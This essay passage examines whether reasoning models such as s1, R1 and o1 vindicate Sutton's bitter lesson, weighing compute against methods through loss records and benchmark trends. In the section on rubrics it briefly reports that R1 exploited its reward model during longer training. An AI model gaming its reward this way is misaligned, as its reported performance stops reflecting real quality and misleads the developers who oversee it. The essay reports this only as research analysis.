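Even a small number of training examples can have a large effect. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, started with 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a chain of thought for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two smaller models could solve, then chose 1,000 that covered many subjects, favoring those with long chains. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

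They also made the model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so this improvement amounts to two more problems solved. The gains had flattened out after six such extensions, and extending the reasoning too many times could send the model into repetitive loops.

The researchers found that only 53.6% of the 1,000 examples had correct answers. As with Llama, the model seems to have learned a way of reasoning more than facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the result to mean that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. That is plausible, since 1,000 examples can't teach much mathematics. But human judgment in selecting the examples mattered a great deal. Choosing the questions at random, or by only one of the criteria, lowered the AIME score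 by around 30% on average, and using all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain.

DeepSeek compared learning from examples with learning from reward on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while another learned by distillation from about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1:

| | AIME 2024 | Graduate-level science | LiveCodeBench |
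|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The comparison leaves out the computation used to train R1, whose reasoning came largely from reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters. Distillation passes on the results of that search, so its success here doesn't show that imitation beats trial and error. Similarly, s1's 7 GPU-hours don't include the computation used to train Gemini. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is an efficient way to improve small models, but that going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

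The examples also came from a model, so it is hard to say whose knowledge they contain. R1 learned from reasoning chains that R1-Zero produced, and R1-Zero was given no human examples during its reinforcement learning. But people rewrote some of those chains, and all the models involved were trained on human text. Distillation shows that examples of reasoning can greatly improve a model of a given size, but not that the examples have to come from people.

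### Whether the same training would have worked in 2022

If computation and reinforcement learning were enough, the recipe for R1-Zero should also have worked on older base models. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) provides partial evidence from a similar method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which trains a model on its own successful attempts. The researchers used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and put a few worked examples in the prompt to get it started.

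The model could learn nothing from problems it always failed, so training included a second step. The model was given the right answer, wrote reasoning to justify it, and was then trained on that reasoning as if it had received no hint. This method is general and contains no advice on solving any particular problem.

STaR worked well on easy tasks. It raised GPT-J's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense from 36.6% to 72.5%, about the same as a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained directly on the answers. On addition problems with up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5%, though it had at first solved fewer than 1% of the two-digit ones. However, the prompt had demonstrated how to add column by column and carry digits, the kind of human method that R1-Zero did without.

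The method did much worse on grade-school mathematics. GPT-J's score rose from 3.1% to 10.7% over dozens of rounds, and by the end the method had found usable reasoning for only 28.7% of the training problems. It failed with GPT-2, an even older model, on addition. Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the starting model must already have some ability to reason.

A modern algorithm would probably have done better. STaR ignores wrong attempts, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Zelikman and colleagues also used far less computation than DeepSeek. If GPT-J solved every grade-school problem 3.1% of the time, about 40% of groups of 16 attempts would include a correct answer, which is enough to learn from. On the AIME, however, a model that can only guess gets an answer right about once in 1,000 attempts, so GRPO would mostly have reinforced lucky guesses.

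Stronger models than GPT-J also existed at the time. Minerva, which Google built in 2022 by training a much larger model on mathematical text, solved about a third of competition problems in one attempt. Reinforcement learning on Minerva would have had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. The method might therefore have worked in 2022 for a company with a very large model and a good collection of mathematical text, but not for most researchers.

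DeepSeek's failed experiments also suggest that the success of reinforcement learning depends on the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning gave no meaningful improvement on the AIME for early base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

DeepSeek later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that specializes in mathematics, so size was not the only thing that mattered. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for a version that its developers had trained to follow instructions. Its concentrated training on mathematical text most likely partly made up for its small size.

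Another reason DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B is that it came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so its pretraining text couldn't have included reasoning copied from o1. DeepSeek-V3 lacks this protection. DeepSeek says it used only web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data on purpose, but some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. The Qwen result makes it unlikely that R1-Zero's gains depended on such text. Both base models were still trained on a great deal of mathematics written by people.

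### Problems, environments and rubrics

A model trained without examples of reasoning still needs problems to practice on. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because it couldn't check them reliably.

Checking code also took some work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 contest problems whose official tests weren't public, and had a language model write programs to generate new tests. DeepSeek then used solutions known to be correct to remove faulty tests, and solutions known to be wrong to find the tests that caught mistakes. Although computation produced the tests, people wrote the contest problems.

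Developers increasingly build environments, which are programs that set tasks and check the results. *RLVE* (2025) uses environments that adapt to the model, so problems become harder as it improves. Such an environment can generate as many problems as the developer wants. Human effort then grows with the number of task types rather than the number of problems, which fits Sutton's argument much better than 800,000 labels made by hand.

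An environment contains human knowledge of what the task is and how to recognize success, but need not contain knowledge of how to succeed. People also supplied Go programs with the rules and the method of scoring. By that precedent, hand-built environments are compatible with premise 3. But Go needed one environment, while a general assistant may need thousands, and the choice of environments affects what the model learns to do. If gains stay mostly within the tasks that developers provide, as Ord suspects, people will have to keep supplying new tasks.

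Rubrics are a bigger problem for the premise. A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge, usually another language model, uses to grade work with no single right answer, such as a research report. An answer key covers only the result, but a rubric can also give credit for considering other explanations or presenting reasons in a sensible order. People who write such criteria are telling the model, at least in part, how to think.

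Rewards that depend on human judgment also seem to scale less well. For general requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that a language model had compared, using instructions on what makes an answer helpful. It used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training led R1 to exploit them. For tasks without a reliable verifier, it relied on human-annotated examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Computation has therefore helped most in areas where human judgment plays the smallest part in the reward.

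### Whether the human contribution is temporary

Defenders of Sutton can argue that the remaining human knowledge is only needed temporarily. AlphaGo is the usual example. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved it through self-play. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and became much stronger. On this view, human text and cold-start examples save computation today, and developers will drop them when computation is cheap enough.

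The history of reasoning models supports this up to a point. Within two years, leading developers had moved from grading each step by hand to rewarding final answers. R1-Zero then showed that reinforcement learning could work without examples of reasoning, and o3 showed that it could work without a human-designed contest strategy. DeepSeek also argues that models may do better without human examples, because people who write out solutions tend to omit the checking and rethinking that a model needs to learn, and a model that copies them may explore less.

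But no language model has yet been trained entirely without human text, and this is where the analogy with Go is weakest. Two programs that play random legal moves will eventually finish a game, and one of them will win, so there is something to learn from the first game. An untrained language model couldn't read the question, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it would write a particular five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. AlphaGo Zero could replace human games with its own because the rules of Go were enough to define the task, whereas most tasks people give language models get their meaning from human language.

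Formal mathematics is the most likely exception, since Lean has exact rules and checks proofs without a human judge. A system could in principle begin with the axioms and generate its own statements to prove. AlphaProof instead started from a pretrained language model, and its 80 million formal statements came from problems people had written.

How much this weakens premise 3 depends on what counts as built-in knowledge. If all human text counts, the premise is false for every reasoning model so far. Sutton applied a looser standard to speech recognition, one that allows learning from human data, and R1-Zero largely satisfies the premise by that standard. People gave it text, problems and a way to check answers, but no instructions on how to reason. R1 and Kimi k1.5 satisfy it less fully because their developers chose examples partly to demonstrate good habits.

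The looser standard still doesn't explain the Llama result, in which a few million tokens of the right text separated a model that improved from one that barely did. A larger version of that experiment could show whether such text is necessary or only speeds up learning. Researchers would pretrain one model on text rich in checking and backtracking and another on text with very little of either, then give both far more reinforcement learning than Gandhi and colleagues did. If the second model eventually caught up, the human habits would only have saved computation. If it stayed behind, or fell further behind as training continued, reinforcement learning would depend on those habits in a way that Sutton's account doesn't allow for.

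## Dividing the credit between compute and methods

According to Premise 4, the gains come from computation, and the change of method alone would not have produced them. A proper test would require training a frontier model with older methods and a current compute budget, which no company has an incentive to do. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released records of how well their base models predict text before any reinforcement learning. These records are a partial substitute for that test because they let us compare models whose pretraining was about equally good and see how much their abilities still differ.

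### What log-perplexity measures

Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, measures how badly a base model predicts text that it didn't see in training. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where $p$ for the last word is the probability the model gave to "chocolate" after the first three words. We take the negative logarithm of $p$ for every token and average the results.

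If a model gave three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 15%, the negative logarithms would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.90, and their average, the log-perplexity, would be 0.90. GPT-4 scored close to this on OpenAI's test. Even a perfect predictor would score above zero on real text, because real text is not completely predictable.

### Rising ability with little change in loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. He wanted to give developers a shared measure for limiting the pace of AI, but the figures also help divide the credit between compute and methods. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out set of its own code.

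The table lists scores for some of these models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Released | Log-perplexity of base model | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.99 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 128.3 |
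| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 146.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | close to GPT-4 | 152.0 |

The loss figures are approximate. Those for the two oldest models come from KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), and the other numbers from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The index scores are from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

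Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, log-perplexity fell by about 0.08 and the index rose by 7 points. Over almost three years after that, log-perplexity barely changed and the index rose by 26 points. The early scores are uncertain, but GPT-5.2's lowest plausible score, 149, is far above GPT-4's highest plausible score, 133. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

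Anthropic's models show the same pattern over a shorter period. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published its loss curve in reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a similar index. Anthropic tested its models on its own code, so its loss values can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. But the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one data set because it appears at two companies.

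These comparisons roughly hold pretraining quality fixed and vary what comes after it. With GPT-4.5, OpenAI did roughly the reverse, improving the pretraining and leaving out the reasoning training. GPT-4.5's base model predicts code better than o1's does, yet GPT-4.5 scored 5 points lower on the index. Relative to GPT-4o, better pretraining came with a gain of 9 points and reasoning training with a gain of 14. Some of the 9 points may have come from improvements in ordinary post-training, because GPT-4.1, another model without reasoning training, scored about the same as GPT-4.5 two months later.

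GPT-5's gains are also hard to explain by the size of its training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 13 points higher than GPT-4.5. This is strong evidence against the strict reading of Sutton's essay, that scale is all a developer needs. It is weaker evidence against the importance of computation in general, because GPT-5 uses much more computation on each answer, which the training total excludes.

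### How good the control is

OpenAI's test set is small, as the company admits, and contains only code. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could have distorted the early part of the series. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for it. If a new tokenizer covers the same code with 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before will have a log-perplexity about 5% higher, because the same total is divided among fewer tokens. GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96, a bigger change than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. So pretraining may have improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4o without showing up in the figures. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 is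 safer because all three came after the change.

Ord also objects that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked this with open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) and found similar results on code, web text and a mixture of other material. A growing emphasis on code also can't easily explain why the loss stayed level, because it would have made the later models look better at prediction. The true improvement in pretraining up to late 2025 would then have been even smaller. The objection matters more for 2026, when Cotra and Denain find the loss falling about seven times faster than before. From then on, pretraining and post-training were both improving quickly, so OpenAI's series can no longer serve as a control.

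A more basic weakness is that two base models with the same loss need not be equally good starting points. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is. More realistically, training a small Llama model on a few million tokens of text showing backtracking and checking greatly improved how well it learned from reinforcement learning. So little text would hardly affect the loss on a set of OpenAI's code. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI may have chosen pretraining text that made its models easier to improve with reinforcement learning, and the loss wouldn't show it.

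Equal loss doesn't imply equal computation either. A developer with better pretraining methods can reach the same loss with less computation, so loss might stay level even while efficiency improves rapidly. The control therefore holds roughly constant how well the base model predicts text, but not how much computation was used to train it.

### Whether later methods only harness pretraining

Pachocki interprets the same figures differently, writing that the many techniques in modern AI are "mostly harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka similarly holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets it use that knowledge.

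The table seems to contradict this, because most of the improvement came while prediction did not improve. KIberblick reports that Pachocki acknowledges the problem, with the caveat that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capabilities without lowering perplexity. If reasoning training is only a harness, that harness raised scores on the index more between 2023 and 2025 than the improvement in pretraining from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did.

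But a harness can add a lot and still depend entirely on the model it is attached to. According to Pachocki, chains of thought became useful at GPT-4's level of loss, which was the starting point for reasoning models. Results from earlier models support him. Training GPT-J on its own successful attempts did little for its grade-school mathematics, and DeepSeek got no meaningful gain on the AIME from its early small base models. So Pachocki is probably right that reasoning training needs a good predictor, but it doesn't follow that the predictor deserves most of the credit. When the gains depend on both the predictor and the training, asking which accounts for most of them has no useful answer.

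His reading is also close to the view of Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning brings out abilities the base model already has. The loss figures can't show whether that view is right, because they would look the same whether o1 had learned entirely new abilities or had only become far more reliable at old ones.

### The estimate from open-weight models

OpenAI's series has few models, and they come from one company. In November 2026, Ivanov tried to estimate the same effect statistically, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Their sizes ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each base model on text from after every model's training data ended, adjusted it so that the tokenizer made no difference, and fitted the equation

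$$\text{index score} = a + b \times \text{log-perplexity} + c \times \text{release date}$$

The coefficient $c$ measures how much higher a model tends to score for each year later it is released, given the same base-model loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved as a group, with an interval of 35% to 75%. So if two developers started from equally good base models a year apart, we would expect the later one's model to score higher by about half of a normal year's progress.

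Ivanov's estimate fits OpenAI's figures fairly well. The index rose by 9.7 points in almost exactly a year from o1 to GPT-5.2, slightly above the top of Ivanov's interval, with little change in loss. It had risen by 14 points in only seven months from GPT-4o to o1. Ivanov's estimate leaves out that earlier jump because his sample included only reasoning models.

Both halves of the progress reflect a mix of compute and methods, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The 6.9 points include everything that changed after pretraining: more computation for reinforcement learning, better algorithms and training tasks, and longer chains of thought. They may also include distillation from stronger models and improvements in pretraining data that loss on these texts doesn't capture. The other half, which goes with lower loss, came partly from bigger training runs and partly from better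 pretraining methods.

To separate the effects of compute and methods, Ivanov would need to know how much reinforcement learning compute each developer used, which few developers publish, and how many tokens each model used on the benchmarks. Adding those quantities to his equation might still not work, because developers have increased all of them together over a short period. With only 19 models, he couldn't reliably tell their effects apart.

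The equation accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores. Most variations in method changed the result little, and even the larger shifts, such as the one from looking at only one company's models, were within the margin of error. Ivanov isn't sure that the figure applies to closed models. The share also depends on what developers chose to work on. OpenAI's share between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 was close to 100% because its models' loss hardly changed, and that share would have been lower if the company had put more effort into pretraining.

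### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Another approach is to measure how much less computation a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

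At the rate in Sutton's slides, cheaper computation adds a 1.6-fold improvement each year. Because the gains from algorithms and cheaper computation multiply, we can use logarithms to compare their shares. For a developer with a fixed budget, algorithms would supply about 80% of the yearly growth in what the budget could achieve, and cheaper computation the other 20%. In practice, computation has contributed more than this because budgets have grown a great deal. But the extra came from companies choosing to spend more, rather than from the falling prices that Sutton's essay relies on.

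Kaplan goes further, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That limit is still about 30 times what the usual formula gives for DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. Kaplan can see figures that outsiders have to guess, and he says their guesses about Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If so, outsiders have probably attributed too much of Anthropic's progress to computation rather than algorithms.

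Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers use computation to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. The study by Khatri and colleagues is a small-scale example. If most new algorithms come from searches like this, computation deserves part of the credit for them. Sutton would welcome that if the search were automatic. So far people have chosen most of what to try, although AI systems now do a growing share of the work.

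### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the last two years of its data as over the two years before, and that the change most likely came in April 2024. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Progress on that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024.

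Epoch AI links both changes to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But the first change is dated to April 2024, five months before o1-preview came out. The best explanation may be that the date is imprecise, because a break in a trend is hard to place when only a few models set new records each year. Ordinary improvements before o1 could also account for some of the acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the connection with reasoning models more directly. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on four measures of ability, then checks how well each curve predicts the next six months. On three of the measures, the most accurate predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

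We would expect a new method that helps by a fixed amount to raise the line's starting point. A steeper line suggests that the method also increased how much developers gained from each further year of work and spending, as in the made-up grid where high compute helped more with the new recipe. But reinforcement learning budgets also grew extremely fast in this period, from almost nothing, so the line could be steeper because computation grew faster, rather than because it brought better returns. Epoch AI warns that longer answers, more reinforcement learning and chains of thought all arrived within a few months of each other. Several smooth accelerating curves also predicted individual measures nearly as well as the two lines did.

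The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might have gone undetected. Still, the other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. If computation alone had produced the gains, it's not clear why they would be concentrated there. The concentration makes more sense if computation helps mainly where the new methods can use it.

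### Why the contributions can't simply be added

Some algorithmic improvements work equally well at any scale. If a new method halves the computation needed for every level of performance, researchers can measure its benefit separately from that of a larger computing budget and multiply the two. A tenfold larger budget and a sixfold gain in efficiency would together equal a 60-fold larger budget with the old method.

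Other improvements change how quickly performance rises with computation, and their value depends on the budget. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$ with an old method and $C^{-0.06}$ with a new one, where $C$ is the compute in units that make the methods equal at $C = 1$. To match the new method, a developer who uses the old one needs $C^{1.2}$ units, so the new method saves a factor of

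$$\frac{C^{1.2}}{C} = C^{0.2}$$

With a thousand units of compute, the new method performs as well as the old one would with four times as much. That multiple rises to 16 with a million units and 63 with a billion, without any further invention. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened in much the same way in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues.

Reasoning training also seems to become more valuable with scale, because it needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. A single number such as "sixfold a year" is therefore an average over the budgets that developers had. It doesn't measure how much the same algorithms would have achieved with 2019 budgets.

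The o1 announcement contains enough to fill in a rough grid for inference compute, using scores on the AIME:

| | Low inference compute | High inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 13% |
| o1 | about 20% | about 80% |

GPT-4o's high figure comes from majority voting over 64 answers, and o1's comes from about a hundred times more thinking than was used for its low figure. More inference compute alone adds 4 points, and o1's training alone adds about 11. Together they add about 71, so roughly 56 of those points require both.

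The grid is approximate. OpenAI didn't say how much computation o1 used at its lowest setting, and it may have been more than GPT-4o used for one answer. Majority voting is also a poor way to use a lot of computation, so GPT-4o might have done somewhat better with another method. And o1's row reflects both the new recipe and the computation OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning. But the interaction is so large that these problems are unlikely to remove it. GPT-4o had a base model with the same loss as o1's and gained almost nothing from the extra computation, while o1 with little time to think was only moderately better than GPT-4o.

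Premise 4 is therefore half right. Most of the gains depended on computation, but they also required the new method, because the old recipe had no good way to use that computation. This is less of a problem for Sutton than it may seem, since his own examples needed new methods before massive computation was useful, but it is a serious problem for anyone who takes his essay to mean that researchers can leave the methods alone and wait for bigger computers.

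## Sutton's own verdict and the replies to it

In an August 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton explained that the bitter lesson is about improving algorithms. "You need fancy algorithms", he said, as long as they scale with computation. So he has no reason to object that reasoning models needed a new method. His doubts about language models concern what they learn from and whether they keep learning.

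### Imitation without a goal

He explained these doubts in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. For Sutton, intelligence means working out what to do by acting and seeing what happens. A language model instead learns from records of what people did, which he calls mimicry.

Patel suggested that this mimicry gives a model a prior, a set of reasonable first guesses that it can later improve through experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a prior is an initial belief about the truth, so it makes sense only if something can later show whether the belief was right. In his view, a language model has no such ground truth, because nothing in a conversation shows what it should have said. He added that without a goal, no reply is better or worse than another.

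Patel objected that a model predicts the next token and adjusts when it is wrong. Sutton replied that the next token is the model's own action, not a prediction of how the world will respond. This distinction is less sharp than he makes it, because a model pretrained on written conversations has to predict the replies as well as the remarks. But during pretraining the model cannot try a different remark and see the reply, which is the part Sutton cares about.

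Sutton was less certain whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, calling it "an interesting question". They use massive computation, but they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models one more example of a method built on human knowledge that was eventually surpassed. By August 2026 he had settled on calling them both a positive and a negative example, though the negative part is still mostly a forecast, unlike the positive part, which has already happened.

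In July 2026 Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. The Chinese journalist 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, reports that Sutton repeated the bitter lesson in a Shanghai lecture a few days later and presented an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would set its own subproblems, learn a skill for solving each, and plan with those skills in large steps. Sutton admitted that nobody can build it yet.

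On the same day, Sutton told reporters that the past eight years had disappointed him because the field had concentrated on human data after AlphaGo and AlphaZero had shown what learning from simulated experience could do. But he also said that the arrival of agents is a turning point that lets the field explore that approach again (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*).

In the transcript of his Sequoia interview, Sutton guessed that the fluent use of language is 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in that part of the problem and complained that people treat it as the whole. Sequoia's summary of the interview instead attributes about a quarter of intelligence to language models themselves.

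### What he says about reasoning training

Most of these remarks are about pretraining or models in use. Sutton has said much less about reinforcement learning on reasoning. Patel asked him why he didn't think it was a productive direction, given that a model trained this way had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting problems right.

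Sutton answered that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computation, "more like standard planning", while facts about the physical world have to come from experience. He accepted that in mathematics a model can have the goal of finding a proof. By his own account, then, his complaint that language models have no goal doesn't apply to the training that produced o1 and R1. But he denies that success in mathematics shows how to learn about the rest of the world.

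He made a similar point in 2026. In Go, a program knows how each move changes the board, and in formal mathematics, Lean determines how each step changes the state of a proof. He said the missing ability is to learn such a model of the world and then plan with it, and he claimed that the field had no examples of this.

That claim is too strong. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of each game and planned with it, and Sutton's own Dyna algorithm did something similar decades earlier. The claim is much easier to defend in the narrower form Javed immediately gave it, which covers only models built on abstractions that the agent has discovered for itself, such as an athlete's private names for parts of a movement.

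Sutton also doubts that skill at Olympiad problems shows good generalization. One reason he gives is that nobody outside the companies knows what the models saw in training, which is a fair worry given how many old test problems Qwen2.5 had memorized. His other reason, that finding a problem's only right answer needn't count as generalizing, is less convincing. A model could fit its training problems by memorizing the answers, so if it also solves new ones, it has learned something that carries over. The model that Sun and colleagues trained on factory puzzles solved new ones.

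### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Sutton had been more welcoming five months before the interview with Patel. He and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI is leaving an era of human data and entering one in which agents learn mostly from their own interactions. They write that human data can make a system competent at many things but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones, because new theorems and scientific discoveries aren't in the data yet.

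They suggest that the change "may have already started", even for language models, and give two examples from mathematics. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, and its reinforcement learning then generated a hundred million more. They credit DeepSeek's work, the second example, with replacing expert data with data the model generated itself, and they quote DeepSeek's remark about giving a model the right incentives instead of teaching it how to solve a problem. Sutton has therefore co-written a paper that presents R1's training as an early sign of the kind of learning he wants.

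But R1 is a long way from the agents the paper describes, which would have four properties:

- They would live in one long stream of experience and carry what they learn from each part to the next. R1 answers a question and stops.
- They would act in the world and observe it directly, instead of only exchanging text with people.
- Their rewards would come from the effects of their actions, such as a change in a patient's resting heart rate, and not from an expert's opinion of those actions.
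- They would plan and reason in whatever way worked best, which Silver and Sutton think is unlikely to be human language.

It isn't clear whether R1's rewards are the kind Silver and Sutton criticize. They object to systems that learn to match answers "determined by human experts", because the experts may be wrong. They point out that an agent that learned to reason from the human thoughts and answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. R1's mathematics problems also came with answers determined by experts, but anyone can check the answer to a competition problem, so the answer key records a fact more than a judgment about the model's work. The worry is much more serious for rubrics, which record human opinion.

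### How far the argument applies to reasoning models

A critic who wants to use Sutton's remarks against the claim that reasoning models confirm his essay could argue as follows:

- The learning that matters is learning from the consequences of one's own actions.
- Language models mostly imitate people.
- They stop learning when developers deploy them.
- Their success is therefore not a success for the kind of learning in the bitter lesson.

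This conclusion goes further than Sutton, who still counts language models as partly a positive example.

The point about imitation was accurate for the first reasoning models, at least by share of compute. Imitation took more than 96% of the compute used to train R1-Zero. But the remaining stage produced most of the model's skill at competition mathematics. In that stage the model tried things and saw what worked, which Sutton describes as the scalable method.

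Kyle Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* presents the whole history of language models as a case of the bitter lesson. In his account, developers first trained models on web text, then paid people to write expert examples, until finding and checking those examples became the bottleneck. Reinforcement learning eased it because it improves a model by "outcome-based natural selection", without anyone having to read and correct the model's reasoning. Vedder writes that developers now use most of their training compute for reinforcement learning.

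If that history is right, part of what Sutton predicted has happened inside language models. Examples written by people helped at first, became hard to scale, and gave way to learning from the model's own attempts. But developers kept pretraining and added reinforcement learning to it, so reinforcement learning has only partly replaced human knowledge.

People also still choose the tasks. In an argument against synthetic data, Javed asked who would generate the data if all the engineers at the leading companies went on vacation, which is a good test of whether a method depends on human expertise. A reasoning model would keep producing attempts and the verifier would keep checking them, but nobody would add new kinds of problems, and the gains would slow as the model mastered the old ones.

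Sutton's objection to synthetic data is that the world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it. The Next Web (2026), reporting on the Sequoia interview, points out that this matters least in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. Reasoning models have improved most in these subjects, so their record there is little evidence of how well the method would work on tasks such as Sutton's own example, predicting what an investor is thinking.

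### Learning that stops at deployment

Sutton's other main complaint is that a language model doesn't learn from the people who use it. "Their weights never change", he told Sequoia. An assistant should get to know its user, as a new employee gets to know a company, but a model starts each task with the same weights.

Javed explained that developers can't simply train a model on each conversation, because each new example changes weights that also hold older knowledge. The model then loses some of what it knew, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The coding tool Cursor reduces the problem by pooling data from many users and updating the model in a single batch. Javed accepted two of Cursor's models as examples of continual learning, although they can't learn anything specific to one user.

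Sutton thinks forgetting is "totally curable". He would give every weight its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves after each example. The system would learn these step sizes too, and most would be tiny, which would protect what the network already knows. He would also use an algorithm called continual backpropagation, which keeps adding units with random weights so that the network always has new ones to learn with. Javed believes both methods would work for a language model, but only if developers used them to train a new one from scratch. So the two founders object to how developers train current models, not to the idea that a neural network could learn from text.

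Other critics think the weights matter less. One reply in the discussion of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is that continual learning can be a property of a whole system, which could include notes and stored records as well as a model. Silver and Sutton's paper allows for this view, because a footnote defines reinforcement learning as adapting through trial and error by any means, including changes "in-context", where a model responds to feedback in the text it is reading without changing its weights. By that definition, an agent that tries a fix, sees a test fail and tries another is already learning from experience. Sutton's 2026 position is stricter, and closer to how most people in the field use "learning".

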